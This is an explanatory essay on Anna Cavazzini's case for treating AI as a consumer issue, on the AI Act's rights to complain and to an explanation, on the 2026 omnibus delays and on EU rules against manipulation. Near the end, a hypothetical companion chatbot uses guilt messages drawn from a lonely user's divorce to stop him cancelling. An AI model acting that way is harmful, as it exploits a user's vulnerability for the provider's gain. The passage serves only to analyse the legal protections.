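# Anna Cavazzini on consumer protection against AI harms and rights of redress

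## Cavazzini's role and her case for treating AI as a consumer issue

Anna Cavazzini is a German Green politician who has chaired the European Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) since November 2020. The committee deals with EU law on what businesses may sell in the EU and how they must treat their customers. Together with the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), it led Parliament's work on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on AI systems. Since 2021 Cavazzini has argued that common European rules on AI prevent the single market from fragmenting and protect the people who live in it.

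She has sat in Parliament since 2019 and represents Saxony and Saxony-Anhalt. Before that, she worked in the Parliament, for the German foreign office and the United Nations, and as an adviser to non-governmental organisations, according to the think tank Bruegel's profile *Anna Cavazzini*. She took over as IMCO chair when Petra De Sutter left to become Belgium's deputy prime minister. In *Anna Cavazzini elected new Chair of IMCO committee*, an announcement by her political group, Greens/EFA, she promised to strengthen confidence in the EU through strong consumer protection. She named the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, as the important digital file, but did not mention AI. After the 2024 elections, the committee kept her as chair by acclamation for another two and a half years, Agence Europe reported.

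### What the chair can and cannot do

A committee chair runs the meetings, speaks for the committee in public and signs what it sends to the full Parliament. Under Parliament's rules, the chair, or a vice-chair in her place, also leads the team that negotiates a law with the national governments. The members decide the committee's position by vote, and her vote counts the same as any other member's.

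The rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's version of a bill and leads negotiations over it, has real influence over the text. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists two for the AI Act: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The Greens' position came from their two "shadow" rapporteurs, who follow a bill on behalf of a political group. Greens/EFA named them as Sergey Lagodinsky in LIBE and Kim van Sparrentak in IMCO.

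In June 2026 Parliament approved the AI omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems (those that face strict requirements because of their use, such as scoring people for credit). Cavazzini's name is at the top of the amendment containing the whole agreed text, the European Parliament's *Semplificazione dell'attuazione di regole armonizzate sull'intelligenza artificiale (Omnibus digitale sull'IA)* (2026). She tabled it on behalf of IMCO, alongside LIBE's chair, Javier Zarzalejos; the rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara. She signed as IMCO's chair, so her signature doesn't show whether she approved of the text.

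Cavazzini does not always represent IMCO on AI. According to Keuten's report to the Belgian parliament, *Échange interparlementaire* (2026), vice-chair Christian Doleschal gave the committee's opening remarks when national parliamentarians came to Brussels in April 2026 to discuss how the AI Act was working in practice. Benifei and McNamara lead the working group that follows the Act month by month.

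### How an EU law comes about

The European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote the first draft of the AI Act and proposed it on 21 April 2021, according to IEU Monitoring. The elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then had to agree on a text. The Council settled its position in December 2022. In Parliament, the IMCO and LIBE committees voted on their amendments in May 2023, and the full assembly voted in June. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then met the Commission in closed talks known as trilogues, where some members of the two committees represented Parliament, according to Out-Law News. *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Baccini, 2024) described the last round, in December 2023, as a 36-hour marathon.

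A trilogue deal is provisional until each side accepts it. National ambassadors accepted this one on 2 February 2024, and the two committees did so on 13 February. The full Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Agence Europe, 2024), and ministers gave the final formal consent that spring. Cavazzini's argument relies on the Commission's choice of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, over a directive, which each country would have had to write into its own law, with its own variations.

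### Her argument in her own words

Her fullest statement on AI dates from 2021, when IMCO and a special committee on AI debated the proposed AI Act with Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission. European Interest's *MEPs debate new "AI Act" with EC VP Margrethe Vestager* reports Cavazzini's remarks at length. She named two goals: to avoid fragmentation, so that goods and services can cross borders freely, and "to protect our citizens while doing it". She argued that only a shared rulebook could make the use of AI transparent. She expected AI to do a lot of good, for instance in healthcare and against climate change, but she wanted some certification of risk, human oversight and "tough enforcement to prevent discrimination and potentially disastrous consequences for people's lives".

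In those remarks she spoke of citizens and people, and did not use the word "consumer". But she was not alone in framing AI as a consumer issue. On 20 May 2021 Parliament had passed a resolution on improving the use of AI for European consumers, by 571 votes to 17 with 105 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament in favour of resolution to improve use of AI*. Its rapporteur was Deirdre Clune, an Irish Christian Democrat.

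Her later remarks on AI are short. Clark (2024), in *EU's AI Act passes crucial parliament vote*, reported that after the committee vote of February 2024, which went 71 to 8 with 7 abstentions, she spoke of an overwhelming majority and of "the first AI act in the world". She expressed pride in the result but added no argument. In September 2024 she looked ahead to the new term in an interview, Agence Europe's *Anna Cavazzini says that EU "produced historic legislation" during mandate*, which linked consumer protection to the Green Deal and the competitiveness of the EU economy.

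In February 2025, Cavazzini led an IMCO delegation to Washington. Eunews' *European digital sector under attack in Washington* (2025) reports that she called the removal of American AI safeguards "very worrisome", given how fast the technology was developing, and insisted that Europe "cannot backtrack on our digital rulebook".

Two more statements from 2025 help explain her reasoning, though neither mentions AI. In the European Parliament's *Statement by Internal Market Chair Anna Cavazzini on the Single Market Strategy* (May 2025), she summed up the case for common rules as "One rule replaces 27" and blamed most of the market's remaining barriers on member states that implement and enforce EU law half-heartedly. In the European Parliament's *Statement by Internal Market Chair Anna Cavazzini on the Consumer Agenda 2025-2030* (November 2025), she called for reducing "the massive power imbalance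 between consumers and dominant big tech", welcomed the plan for a Digital Fairness Act against addictive design and manipulation, and made enforcement the top priority. There is no sign of a public statement by her on the 2026 omnibus.

### Testing the premises

Cavazzini has never set her case out as a formal argument. Put together from these statements, it seems to need four premises:

1. Consumers know less than the businesses they deal with, and have less power.
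2. AI widens that gap.
3. A single EU rulebook serves buyers and firms alike.
4. Rules without enforcement fail.

Consumer law exists because buyers are at a disadvantage. Cavazzini talks more about companies' power than about buyers' lack of knowledge, and the two problems call for different remedies. Someone who understands an app store's terms perfectly may still have no alternative to it. Transparency, which she stressed in 2021, helps buyers who lack information but does little about dependence or designs that exploit a weakness. Her 2025 concern with addictive design fits the problem of power better. Her focus on big tech is also narrower than the disadvantage that consumer law addresses. A small lender that buys a credit-scoring program isn't big tech, but it also knows far more about the decision than the applicant does.

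The claim that AI makes things worse has the least support in her own statements. Better evidence comes from the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the review found three main directives still sound in principle but increasingly ineffective against "dark patterns" (interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make), influencer marketing, addictive design and personalisation. Influencer marketing does not need AI, but personalisation often does, and it plausibly widens the gap between seller and buyer because the seller's system collects information about the buyer, who learns nothing about the system. However, a chatbot can also help consumers by reading the small print, comparing tariffs or drafting a letter of complaint. The claim therefore probably holds where a firm's system makes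 or steers the decision and the customer cannot see how, but it may well be false where the customer has the tool.

"One rule replaces 27" correctly describes what a regulation does to national laws, but a regulation does not reduce the number of EU laws that apply to the same product. Much of the complaint from business is now about this overlap. When the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act in November 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, objected to its overlap with existing EU rules (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules Despite Commission's Recent Pledge*). A regulation also does not guarantee consistent supervision across countries. The AI Act leaves much of the checking to national market surveillance authorities, which make sure products obey the law. According to Keuten, Benifei told the April 2026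 meeting that only eight member states had designated one as their central contact point by March, although the duty to do so had applied since August 2025. Companies and customers in the other nineteen had no official contact point.

Those figures also make enforcement the best supported of her four premises. Benifei added a warning that unequal resources and fragmented supervision have caused trouble under the EU's data protection law. Cavazzini's remedy is an EU-level market surveillance authority. She has argued for it mainly in the context of online shopping, comparing the existing authorities there to David facing Goliath, and has not specified whether it should police AI systems.

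Someone can agree with Cavazzini about enforcement without accepting her conclusion that more rules are needed. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three retail associations also asked for effective enforcement, and wanted lawmakers to spare compliant businesses unnecessary new burdens. If the problem is that nobody applies the existing rules, a retailer can fairly ask why more are needed. Cavazzini would have to show that gaps remain even where authorities do their job, and she does say there are such gaps on manipulation. She also focuses almost entirely on public authorities in her statements, and says little about what harmed people can do for themselves, such as complaining under the AI Act or claiming compensation.

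### What the consumer framing leaves out

Consumer protection is one of several distinct reasons for regulating AI. Product safety law is about whether a product can injure someone, so a talking toy whose battery catches fire fails the test even if it was advertised honestly. Fundamental rights law protects people against the police as well as companies, whether or not they have bought anything. People who worry about catastrophic risk have in mind harm too great for any refund or court award to make good, such as the loss of human control over very capable systems. Consumer law governs the relationship between a trader and a customer, and requires honest information, fair treatment and redress, meaning a way to have a wrong corrected or compensated.

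Cavazzini's concerns extend beyond consumer protection. In 2021 she also asked for AI products to be safe and to respect fundamental rights, and her worry about discrimination falls at least as much under LIBE's remit as under her own committee's. Her remark in Washington about American safeguards comes closest to a concern about extreme risks, but she did not specify what she feared.

The consumer frame by itself misses many people. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, where employees and pupils are not the customers of the firm that sells the software. When Parliament passed the Act, Van Sparrentak cited the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which parents dealing with the state stood "empty handed against a computer". The clearest case is the "nudifier", an app that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The customer gets what he paid for and the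 victim is someone else, so giving the buyer honest information would not help her. In *Nudifier ban* (2026), Greens/EFA celebrated the omnibus for outlawing such apps.

### The objection that the rules burden European firms

Industry made its complaint before the Act became law. In November 2023, DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023) noted that only 8% of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75% by 2030, and that barely 3% of the world's AI "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, came from the EU. The signatories worried about the planned rules for general-purpose models and clashes with industry-specific laws.

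The figures show that Europe was behind, but not that the AI Act was the cause, since it had not yet passed. The objection has gained political support anyway. The omnibus, meant to make compliance easier for companies, passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that several groups, including the liberal Renew Europe, still thought the simplification did not go far enough.

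Cavazzini has answered the charge only in general terms. In her May 2025 statement, she describes the single market itself as "a tool of simplification", and she expects an EU surveillance authority to make competition fairer for European companies. In Washington, she said the attacks on EU tech law came from Silicon Valley's giants, not from most of the businesses she had met. Eunews also reports that smaller American firms said they had benefited from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms.

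This is only a partial answer. Following one set of rules costs a firm that sells across borders less than following 27 different ones, but that doesn't determine how strict the one set should be. A start-up in Leipzig with customers only in Germany would have to pay to comply with a strict EU rule and would save little until it began to export. The Digital Markets Act is also a poor comparison, because it binds a few very large companies for the benefit of the others, whereas the AI Act puts duties on small ones too.

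### BEUC and its recorded contacts with Cavazzini

BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is the Brussels federation of national consumer groups that lobbies the EU institutions on their behalf. Its positions on AI have often been close to those of Cavazzini's committee. BEUC's *MEPs push for improvement in AI legislation to protect consumers* (2023) welcomed the text that IMCO and LIBE had just approved as a clear improvement on the Commission's draft. But BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026) attacked Parliament's position for the omnibus negotiations, because it would no longer have treated a wide range of consumer products containing AI, including children's toys, as high-risk.

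Agreement of this kind does not prove that the two worked together. The firmer evidence is her list of declared meetings, which *Anna Cavazzini* (2026), an unofficial copy of Parliament's register, reproduces. Of the 80 meetings between July 2024 and March 2026, three were with BEUC:

| Date | Her capacity | Declared subject |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2024 | Shadow rapporteur | Customs code reform |
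| 16 October 2025 | Committee chair | Customs code reform |
| 28 January 2026 | Committee chair | IMCO priorities |

None of these meetings is labelled as being about AI. The January 2026 conversation may well have covered the omnibus, which was then before Parliament, but the entry does not show this. Cavazzini also declared meetings with Apple in April 2025 and with OpenAI that July, the second under the heading "Digital policy". No joint letter or event on AI by Cavazzini and BEUC has come to light. The list of meetings begins only after the AI Act had become law, so it does not show whether they met about the Act while Parliament was negotiating it.

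## Rights to complain and to get an explanation under the AI Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it put duties on companies but gave no rights to the people their systems assess. The provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market, would have had to test it, document it and allow for human oversight. Someone the system wrongly marked as a bad risk would have had no right under the Act to complain or ask for reasons. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an article from a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, traces the omission to the Commission's confidence in prevention. The Commission expected advance checks to make biased or mistaken decisions rare, and the records companies had to keep to help anyone who went to court under existing law.

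In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add a chapter called "Remedies" to the AI Act. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows no corresponding text from the Commission. The chapter included rights to complain, to take an inactive authority to court, and to get an explanation. It also provided for collective redress, in which a qualified body such as a consumer group brings a court action for many people at once. Cavazzini has made no known statement about any of these four measures.

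### What Parliament won and lost

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | None | People and groups of people, about a system relating to them; the authority must report progress and outcome | Any person or organisation; the authority must take the complaint into account |
| Court action against the authority | None | Yes, including after three months without news | None in the Act itself |
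| Explanation | None | Any high-risk system; covers the input data | Most high-risk uses listed in Annex III; input data not mentioned |
| Collective redress | None | Yes | Yes |

The most serious loss in the negotiations was the right to sue an authority that left a complainant without any response for three months. Parliament had evidently borrowed this right from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, because the amendment still calls the complainant "the data subject". National administrative law may still allow such a suit, and the final Act leaves other remedies intact, but the right to sue can now differ between the 27 member states. Cavazzini had argued for common rules to avoid such differences.

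The right to an explanation also ended up narrower than Parliament wanted. Parliament would have applied it to every high-risk system, including AI built into products, and counted damage to a person's "socio-economic well-being" as grounds for an explanation. It also wanted people to learn which data the system had used about them, so that an applicant could notice, for example, that the data still included a debt she had repaid.

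In one respect, the final Act gives a broader right to complain than Parliament proposed. Organisations can complain as well as individuals, and complainants don't have to be personally affected, so a consumer group can report a system before any of its members has complained.

### Article 85: the right to complain

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the Act as amended in 2026. Under Article 85, any natural or legal person with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 does not require it to investigate the individual case, reply, or decide by a certain date.

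The right authority to complain to is usually a national one. But the AI omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, and of many systems built by the same company that made the general-purpose model they use. The Office may act on Article 85 complaints. If a national authority asks it to look into one of these systems, the Office has four months to say whether it will, but it has no such deadline for ordinary complainants.

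### Article 86: the right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person a right against the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Four conditions apply:

1. The deployer took a decision about her on the basis of the system's output.
2. The system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as credit, jobs, education, public benefits and policing. Critical infrastructure is on the list too, but Article 86 excludes it.
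3. The decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way.
4. She considers that this harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The wording of the fourth condition makes her own view count, so a deployer should not be able to refuse just because it sees no harm. If she meets all four, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. EU or national law may restrict the right, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same thing.

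A less visible exception in Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. AlgoSoc warns that firms could use this to take systems out of the Act's safeguards, which would also remove the right to an explanation. The omnibus kept the duty to document and register such conclusions but cut the information that providers must register. Credit scoring should not qualify for the exception, because Article 6(3) does not allow it for systems that profile people.

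The GDPR contains an older right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but it applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. If the employee does more than rubber-stamp the recommendation, the GDPR right does not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act covers such decisions, as well as decisions that involve no personal data.

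Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have narrowed the gap between the two laws. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, about a German credit agency, the Court held that an automated score can itself be the "decision" if it plays a determining role in what follows. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recounts *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a woman failed an automated credit check for a phone contract and the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. The more a lender relies on the score, the more likely it is that the GDPR applies and Article 86 does not, so Article 86 matters most where a person actually weighs the system's output.

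### Collective redress

The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets qualified bodies, such as consumer associations, sue a business on behalf of many consumers to stop a practice or obtain redress. It covers only breaches of the EU laws listed in its annex. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to that list, with effect from 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

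This solves a practical problem, since few people would sue a bank over one refused loan. But the directive provides only a procedure for bringing claims, so whether the group can win money depends on the law of damages. It also protects people only as consumers, so a job applicant rejected by a recruitment system can use Articles 85 and 86 but not this directive.

### A refused loan, step by step

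Suppose the high-risk duties already apply and a woman asks her bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank runs her details through a credit-scoring system it bought from a software company. A loan officer reads the low score alongside her payslips and turns her down.

She should write to the bank, which is the deployer. The software company, as provider, owes her no explanation under Article 86. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions may not help her because the officer exercised some judgement, unless the score in effect determined the decision. She may also have a right under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles borrowers to an explanation of an automated credit assessment and to a review by a person. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. Where it applies, Article 86 covers only what the directive leaves out.

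From a useful answer, she would learn that the decision was based mostly on the score, and that a short employment record and two late payments had lowered it. If the late payments were not hers, she would then know what to dispute. Article 86 does not clearly entitle her to the data behind the score, but she can ask for her personal data under the GDPR's general right of access and have errors corrected.

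If the bank ignores her, or if its answer suggests that the system treats women worse than men, she can complain under Article 85. The omnibus leaves banks' own systems with national authorities, which for lending is normally the financial supervisor. The supervisor can examine the system, order changes and impose a fine. The maximum fine for breaching the main duties of deployers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

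The list of breaches that carry this fine does not include refusing to give an explanation. Member states must set penalties for any infringement, so a country can still punish a bank for refusing, at a level it chooses. Under the omnibus, the AI Office may fine the companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision, listed or not. A large AI company that refuses a customer an explanation about its own system therefore faces a clearer threat of a penalty than a bank does.

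Under the AI Act, the loan applicant can take her complaint no further than the supervisor. The Act does not oblige the bank to reconsider the loan, any fine goes to public funds, and the supervisor need not tell her what it did. To get money, she would have to bring a claim under other law, such as the GDPR or the rules against discrimination, and might be able to use the bank's explanation as evidence.

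### What BEUC and scholars make of these rights

BEUC's *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023), published as soon as negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, welcomed the right to complain and the possibility of collective redress. But Ursula Pachl, BEUC's deputy director general, called the measures to protect consumers "underwhelming" overall. BEUC objected that the Act left AI-powered toys and virtual assistants largely unregulated because it did not treat them as high-risk. This classification also limits the right to an explanation under Article 86. A parent can complain if a talking toy breaks one of the Act's rules, but cannot use Article 86 to find out why the toy behaved as it did.

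In January 2026 BEUC called for official guidelines on Article 86 under which deployers would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and would have to give reasons within a short deadline whenever they refused to explain. It also wanted consumers to get an explanation first and then take any sign of a breach to the authority under Article 85. This requires explanations detailed enough to expose a breach, such as a lack of human oversight or the use of biased data.

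BEUC also reads Article 86 as covering the specific data used, which is close to what Parliament asked for in 2023 and failed to get. It relies on *Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the Court interpreted "meaningful" information in light of its purpose, which was to let people contest a decision. Article 86 also uses the word "meaningful". The argument is good because the AI Act's preamble describes the explanation as a basis for exercising other rights. Some of BEUC's other requests go beyond what guidelines can do, because guidelines can interpret a law but cannot add duties to it, and Article 86 contains neither a deadline nor a duty to volunteer an explanation. BEUC seems to recognise this limit, since it proposes considering new legislation if guidelines prove insufficient.

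Scholars have doubted how much the right to an explanation adds. AlgoSoc points to its overlap with the GDPR and the narrow list of systems it covers, and suggests that some people might do better to ask a national court for a system's technical documentation and logs. That would require a lawsuit, whereas Article 86 requires only a letter to the organisation that made the decision. AlgoSoc still defends the right as a last resort. Its best example is a public authority that uses an algorithm to identify suspected benefit fraud but leaves the final decision to officials, a situation the GDPR's rule often does not cover.

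*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) raises a different doubt, about whether the explanations will be any good. Using credit scoring as its test case, it finds existing methods of generating explanations inadequate and argues for a broader understanding of "explanation", which it links to "justifiable AI". A chart might show the woman in the example that her postcode lowered her score, but she also needs to know whether the bank was entitled to take it into account.

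### The omnibus and the case for delay

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the leasing industry federation Leaseurope, reports that the Commission wanted to link the new start to the availability of supporting measures. Parliament secured fixed dates instead. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

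Supporters of delay argued that companies could not yet know how to comply. The technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their authorities, and costs were higher than expected. Arba Kokalari, IMCO's rapporteur on the omnibus, argued that "Companies now need clarity on whether they are high risk or not", as quoted in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The case for delay is persuasive for the technical duties of providers, who cannot easily test a product against a standard that does not exist. It is much weaker for explanations, since a bank does not need a European standard to tell a customer how much weight it gave to her score.

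BEUC had objected that too many consumer products would lose their high-risk status. The final law narrowed one of the tests for AI in products. A product's AI can fall under the high-risk rules if it is a "safety component", but a function that serves only the user's convenience or assistance does not make it one.

Support for the omnibus was broad at first. IMCO and LIBE adopted their position on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, and the full Parliament endorsed it eight days later by 569 to 45 (MLex, *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations*, 2026). The committees approved the deal with the Council on 2 June by 93 to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light*, 2026). In the full Parliament's final vote on 16 June, support fell to 423 votes.

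The breakdown by group in HowTheyVote's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains much of the drop. Of the 174 abstentions, 135 came from three groups on the right, which all thought the simplification did not go far enough. The Left cast 31 of the 57 votes against. Most of those who withheld their support therefore wanted looser rules.

Of the Greens, 35 voted in favour, 2 voted against, 9 abstained and 7 did not vote. Agence Europe reported that in the debate the day before, the group said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and there was no need to reopen the Act, but welcomed the ban on nudifier apps. The group totals do not show how Cavazzini voted.

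### Can anyone use Article 86 before December 2027?

Formally, Article 86 is already in force. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 113, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with certain exceptions. The omnibus postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in a later chapter, so its own starting date did not change.

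In practice, people almost certainly cannot yet use Article 86 to demand an explanation of a credit-scoring decision. The article covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and Article 6, which sets the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Even if credit scoring already counted as high-risk because Annex III names it, Article 111 would still be an obstacle. For high-risk systems on the market or in use before the high-risk duties start, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. This condition covers every scoring system that banks use today. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also concludes that the right's practical reach depends on the high-risk timetable.

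Article 111 can limit the right to an explanation well beyond December 2027. If a bank bought its scoring system in 2026 and the design stays the same, a customer it turns down in 2029 may still have no right to an explanation under the Act. The preamble to the omnibus extends the exemption to new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, so people in AlgoSoc's benefit-fraud example may have to wait until then for this right.

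People can already complain under Article 85, but only about breaches of rules that now apply, such as the Act's bans on certain practices and its requirements to disclose the use of AI. The same limit applies to collective actions. Until the high-risk duties begin, someone whose bank refuses her a loan because of a score must rely mainly on the GDPR and consumer credit law for an explanation.

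## Manipulation, dark patterns and generative AI

A right to complain or to get an explanation does little for people manipulated by a website or chatbot, because they usually think the choice was their own. Someone turned down by a bank, by contrast, knows there is a decision to challenge. EU law deals with manipulation mainly by banning certain ways of influencing people, through the AI Act, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 and the Digital Services Act (DSA). On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act.

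None of the three existing laws defines manipulation in its articles. In ordinary use, persuasion means giving a person reasons she can weigh, as when a gym reminds a departing member that rejoining will cost more. Deception means giving her a false belief, for instance that only two hotel rooms are left. Manipulation means exploiting a weakness in how she decides, such as guilt or tiredness, and it can work without any false statement. Dark patterns build deception or manipulation into an interface. Examples include a fake countdown, which is deceptive, and a refusal button that reads "No, I don't care about my family's safety", which is manipulative.

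BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. The figure counts trivial nudges as well as serious traps, and lawmakers also find the two hard to separate. Almost all advertising appeals to feelings, so each law adds conditions to distinguish ordinary salesmanship from abuse.

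### The AI Act's two bans

The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act have applied since February 2025. To show a breach of Article 5(1)(a), on manipulative techniques, an authority must establish four things:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
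3. They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The preamble adds that nobody needs to have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" gives companies a possible defence. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that a chatbot's constant empathy and agreement can come from how developers train language models. A provider could argue that nobody designed the technique.

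Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", whatever technique they use. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The preamble gives extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority as examples of such situations. Loneliness could perhaps count as a social situation, but it isn't an obvious fit.

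Most commercial manipulation probably falls short of the "significant harm" threshold, for which the Act gives no figure. Its preamble refers to sufficiently important effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, including harm that builds up over time. Under the preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves.

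The penalties are a reason to set a high threshold for harm. A company in breach can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and must change the system or take it off the market. Few people would want that for every nagging pop-up. But a trick that costs a million customers €10 each takes €10 million without seriously harming any one of them. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a "group of persons", so an authority could try adding the losses together. That argument is harder to make under Article 5(1)(b), which is meant to protect vulnerable people but mentions only harm to a person.

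### The older rules on unfair practices and platforms

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers any business that deals with consumers, whatever technology it uses. It bans misleading practices and aggressive ones, which involve harassment, coercion or "undue influence" (pressure from a position of power). An authority does not have to prove harm, only that the practice would probably lead the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase or contract that she would not otherwise have made. If the practice foreseeably affects a group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the test is its likely effect on the average member of that group.

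Article 25 of the DSA prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely. It too has no harm threshold. However, it does not apply to practices that the directive or the GDPR already covers, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains, so it adds little when a business is selling to a consumer.

| | AI Act, Article 5 | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | DSA, Article 25 |
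|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Any business dealing with consumers | Online platforms, except small ones |
| Effect on the person | Materially distorted behaviour | A purchase or contract decision she would not otherwise make | Deception, manipulation or a less free choice |
| Harm required | Significant, actual or reasonably likely | None | None |

### A chatbot that pleads with its user

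Take a man who pays €15 a month for a companion chatbot, an app designed to act as a friend or partner. He has told it he has been lonely since his divorce. When he tries to cancel, the app sends messages saying it will be all alone without him and asking how he can abandon it. He feels guilty and pays for another year.

Under the AI Act, the messages look manipulative, especially if the company tested them to see which ones kept customers paying. They also changed his decision. But his €180 loss is unlikely to count as significant harm. The case would be stronger if he had gone into debt or withdrawn from his friends and become depressed, though someone would then have to show that the chatbot was responsible. Roeingh observes that the Act's drafters did not have relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

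The directive suits the case much better. Keeping a subscription counts as a decision about a contract, and the loss need not be large. To judge whether a practice is aggressive, authorities consider whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement, and whether it placed disproportionate obstacles to ending the contract. The company would reply that the cancel button worked and that one sentimental message does not take away an adult's freedom of choice. An authority could well win if the messages were repeated and drew on what he had said about his divorce, but it would have to argue each such case on its facts.

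The DSA adds almost nothing here. It defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, and this conversation is private. Even if the app also let users publish their own chatbot characters, the directive would govern the cancellation instead of Article 25.

If the user were 15, a stricter law might soon apply. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would require companion chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" and, except where safety requires it, to avoid reusing what a child told them in earlier conversations. These rules would not protect the divorced man, because he is an adult. Roeingh welcomes the attention to design but doubts that a provider can tell in advance when ordinary attachment will turn into dependency.

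### Generative AI and the call for investigations

In June 2023, BEUC and consumer groups in 13 countries urged authorities to investigate generative AI under existing law instead of waiting for the AI Act. At the same time, the Norwegian Consumer Council published *Ghost in the Machine*, a report on harms such as manipulation, false information, discrimination and fraud.

The response was piecemeal, and two of the clearest cases come from Italy. In 2025 its data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for unlawful use of personal data and a lack of age checks. The case therefore did not test the rules on manipulation. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot can produce false information. It closed the case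 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. No joint European consumer-law action against a chatbot is publicly known.

The DeepSeek case also shows the limits of consumer law on false advice. A shop whose chatbot misstates the returns policy has probably misled its customer. But if a general assistant gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine, no one has misdescribed a product to make a sale, and an authority can more easily challenge the company's advertising for the assistant than the answer itself. This does not settle whether the person can claim damages.

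Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, though the AI omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. These rules would not have helped the man with the companion app, because he knew it was software when he subscribed.

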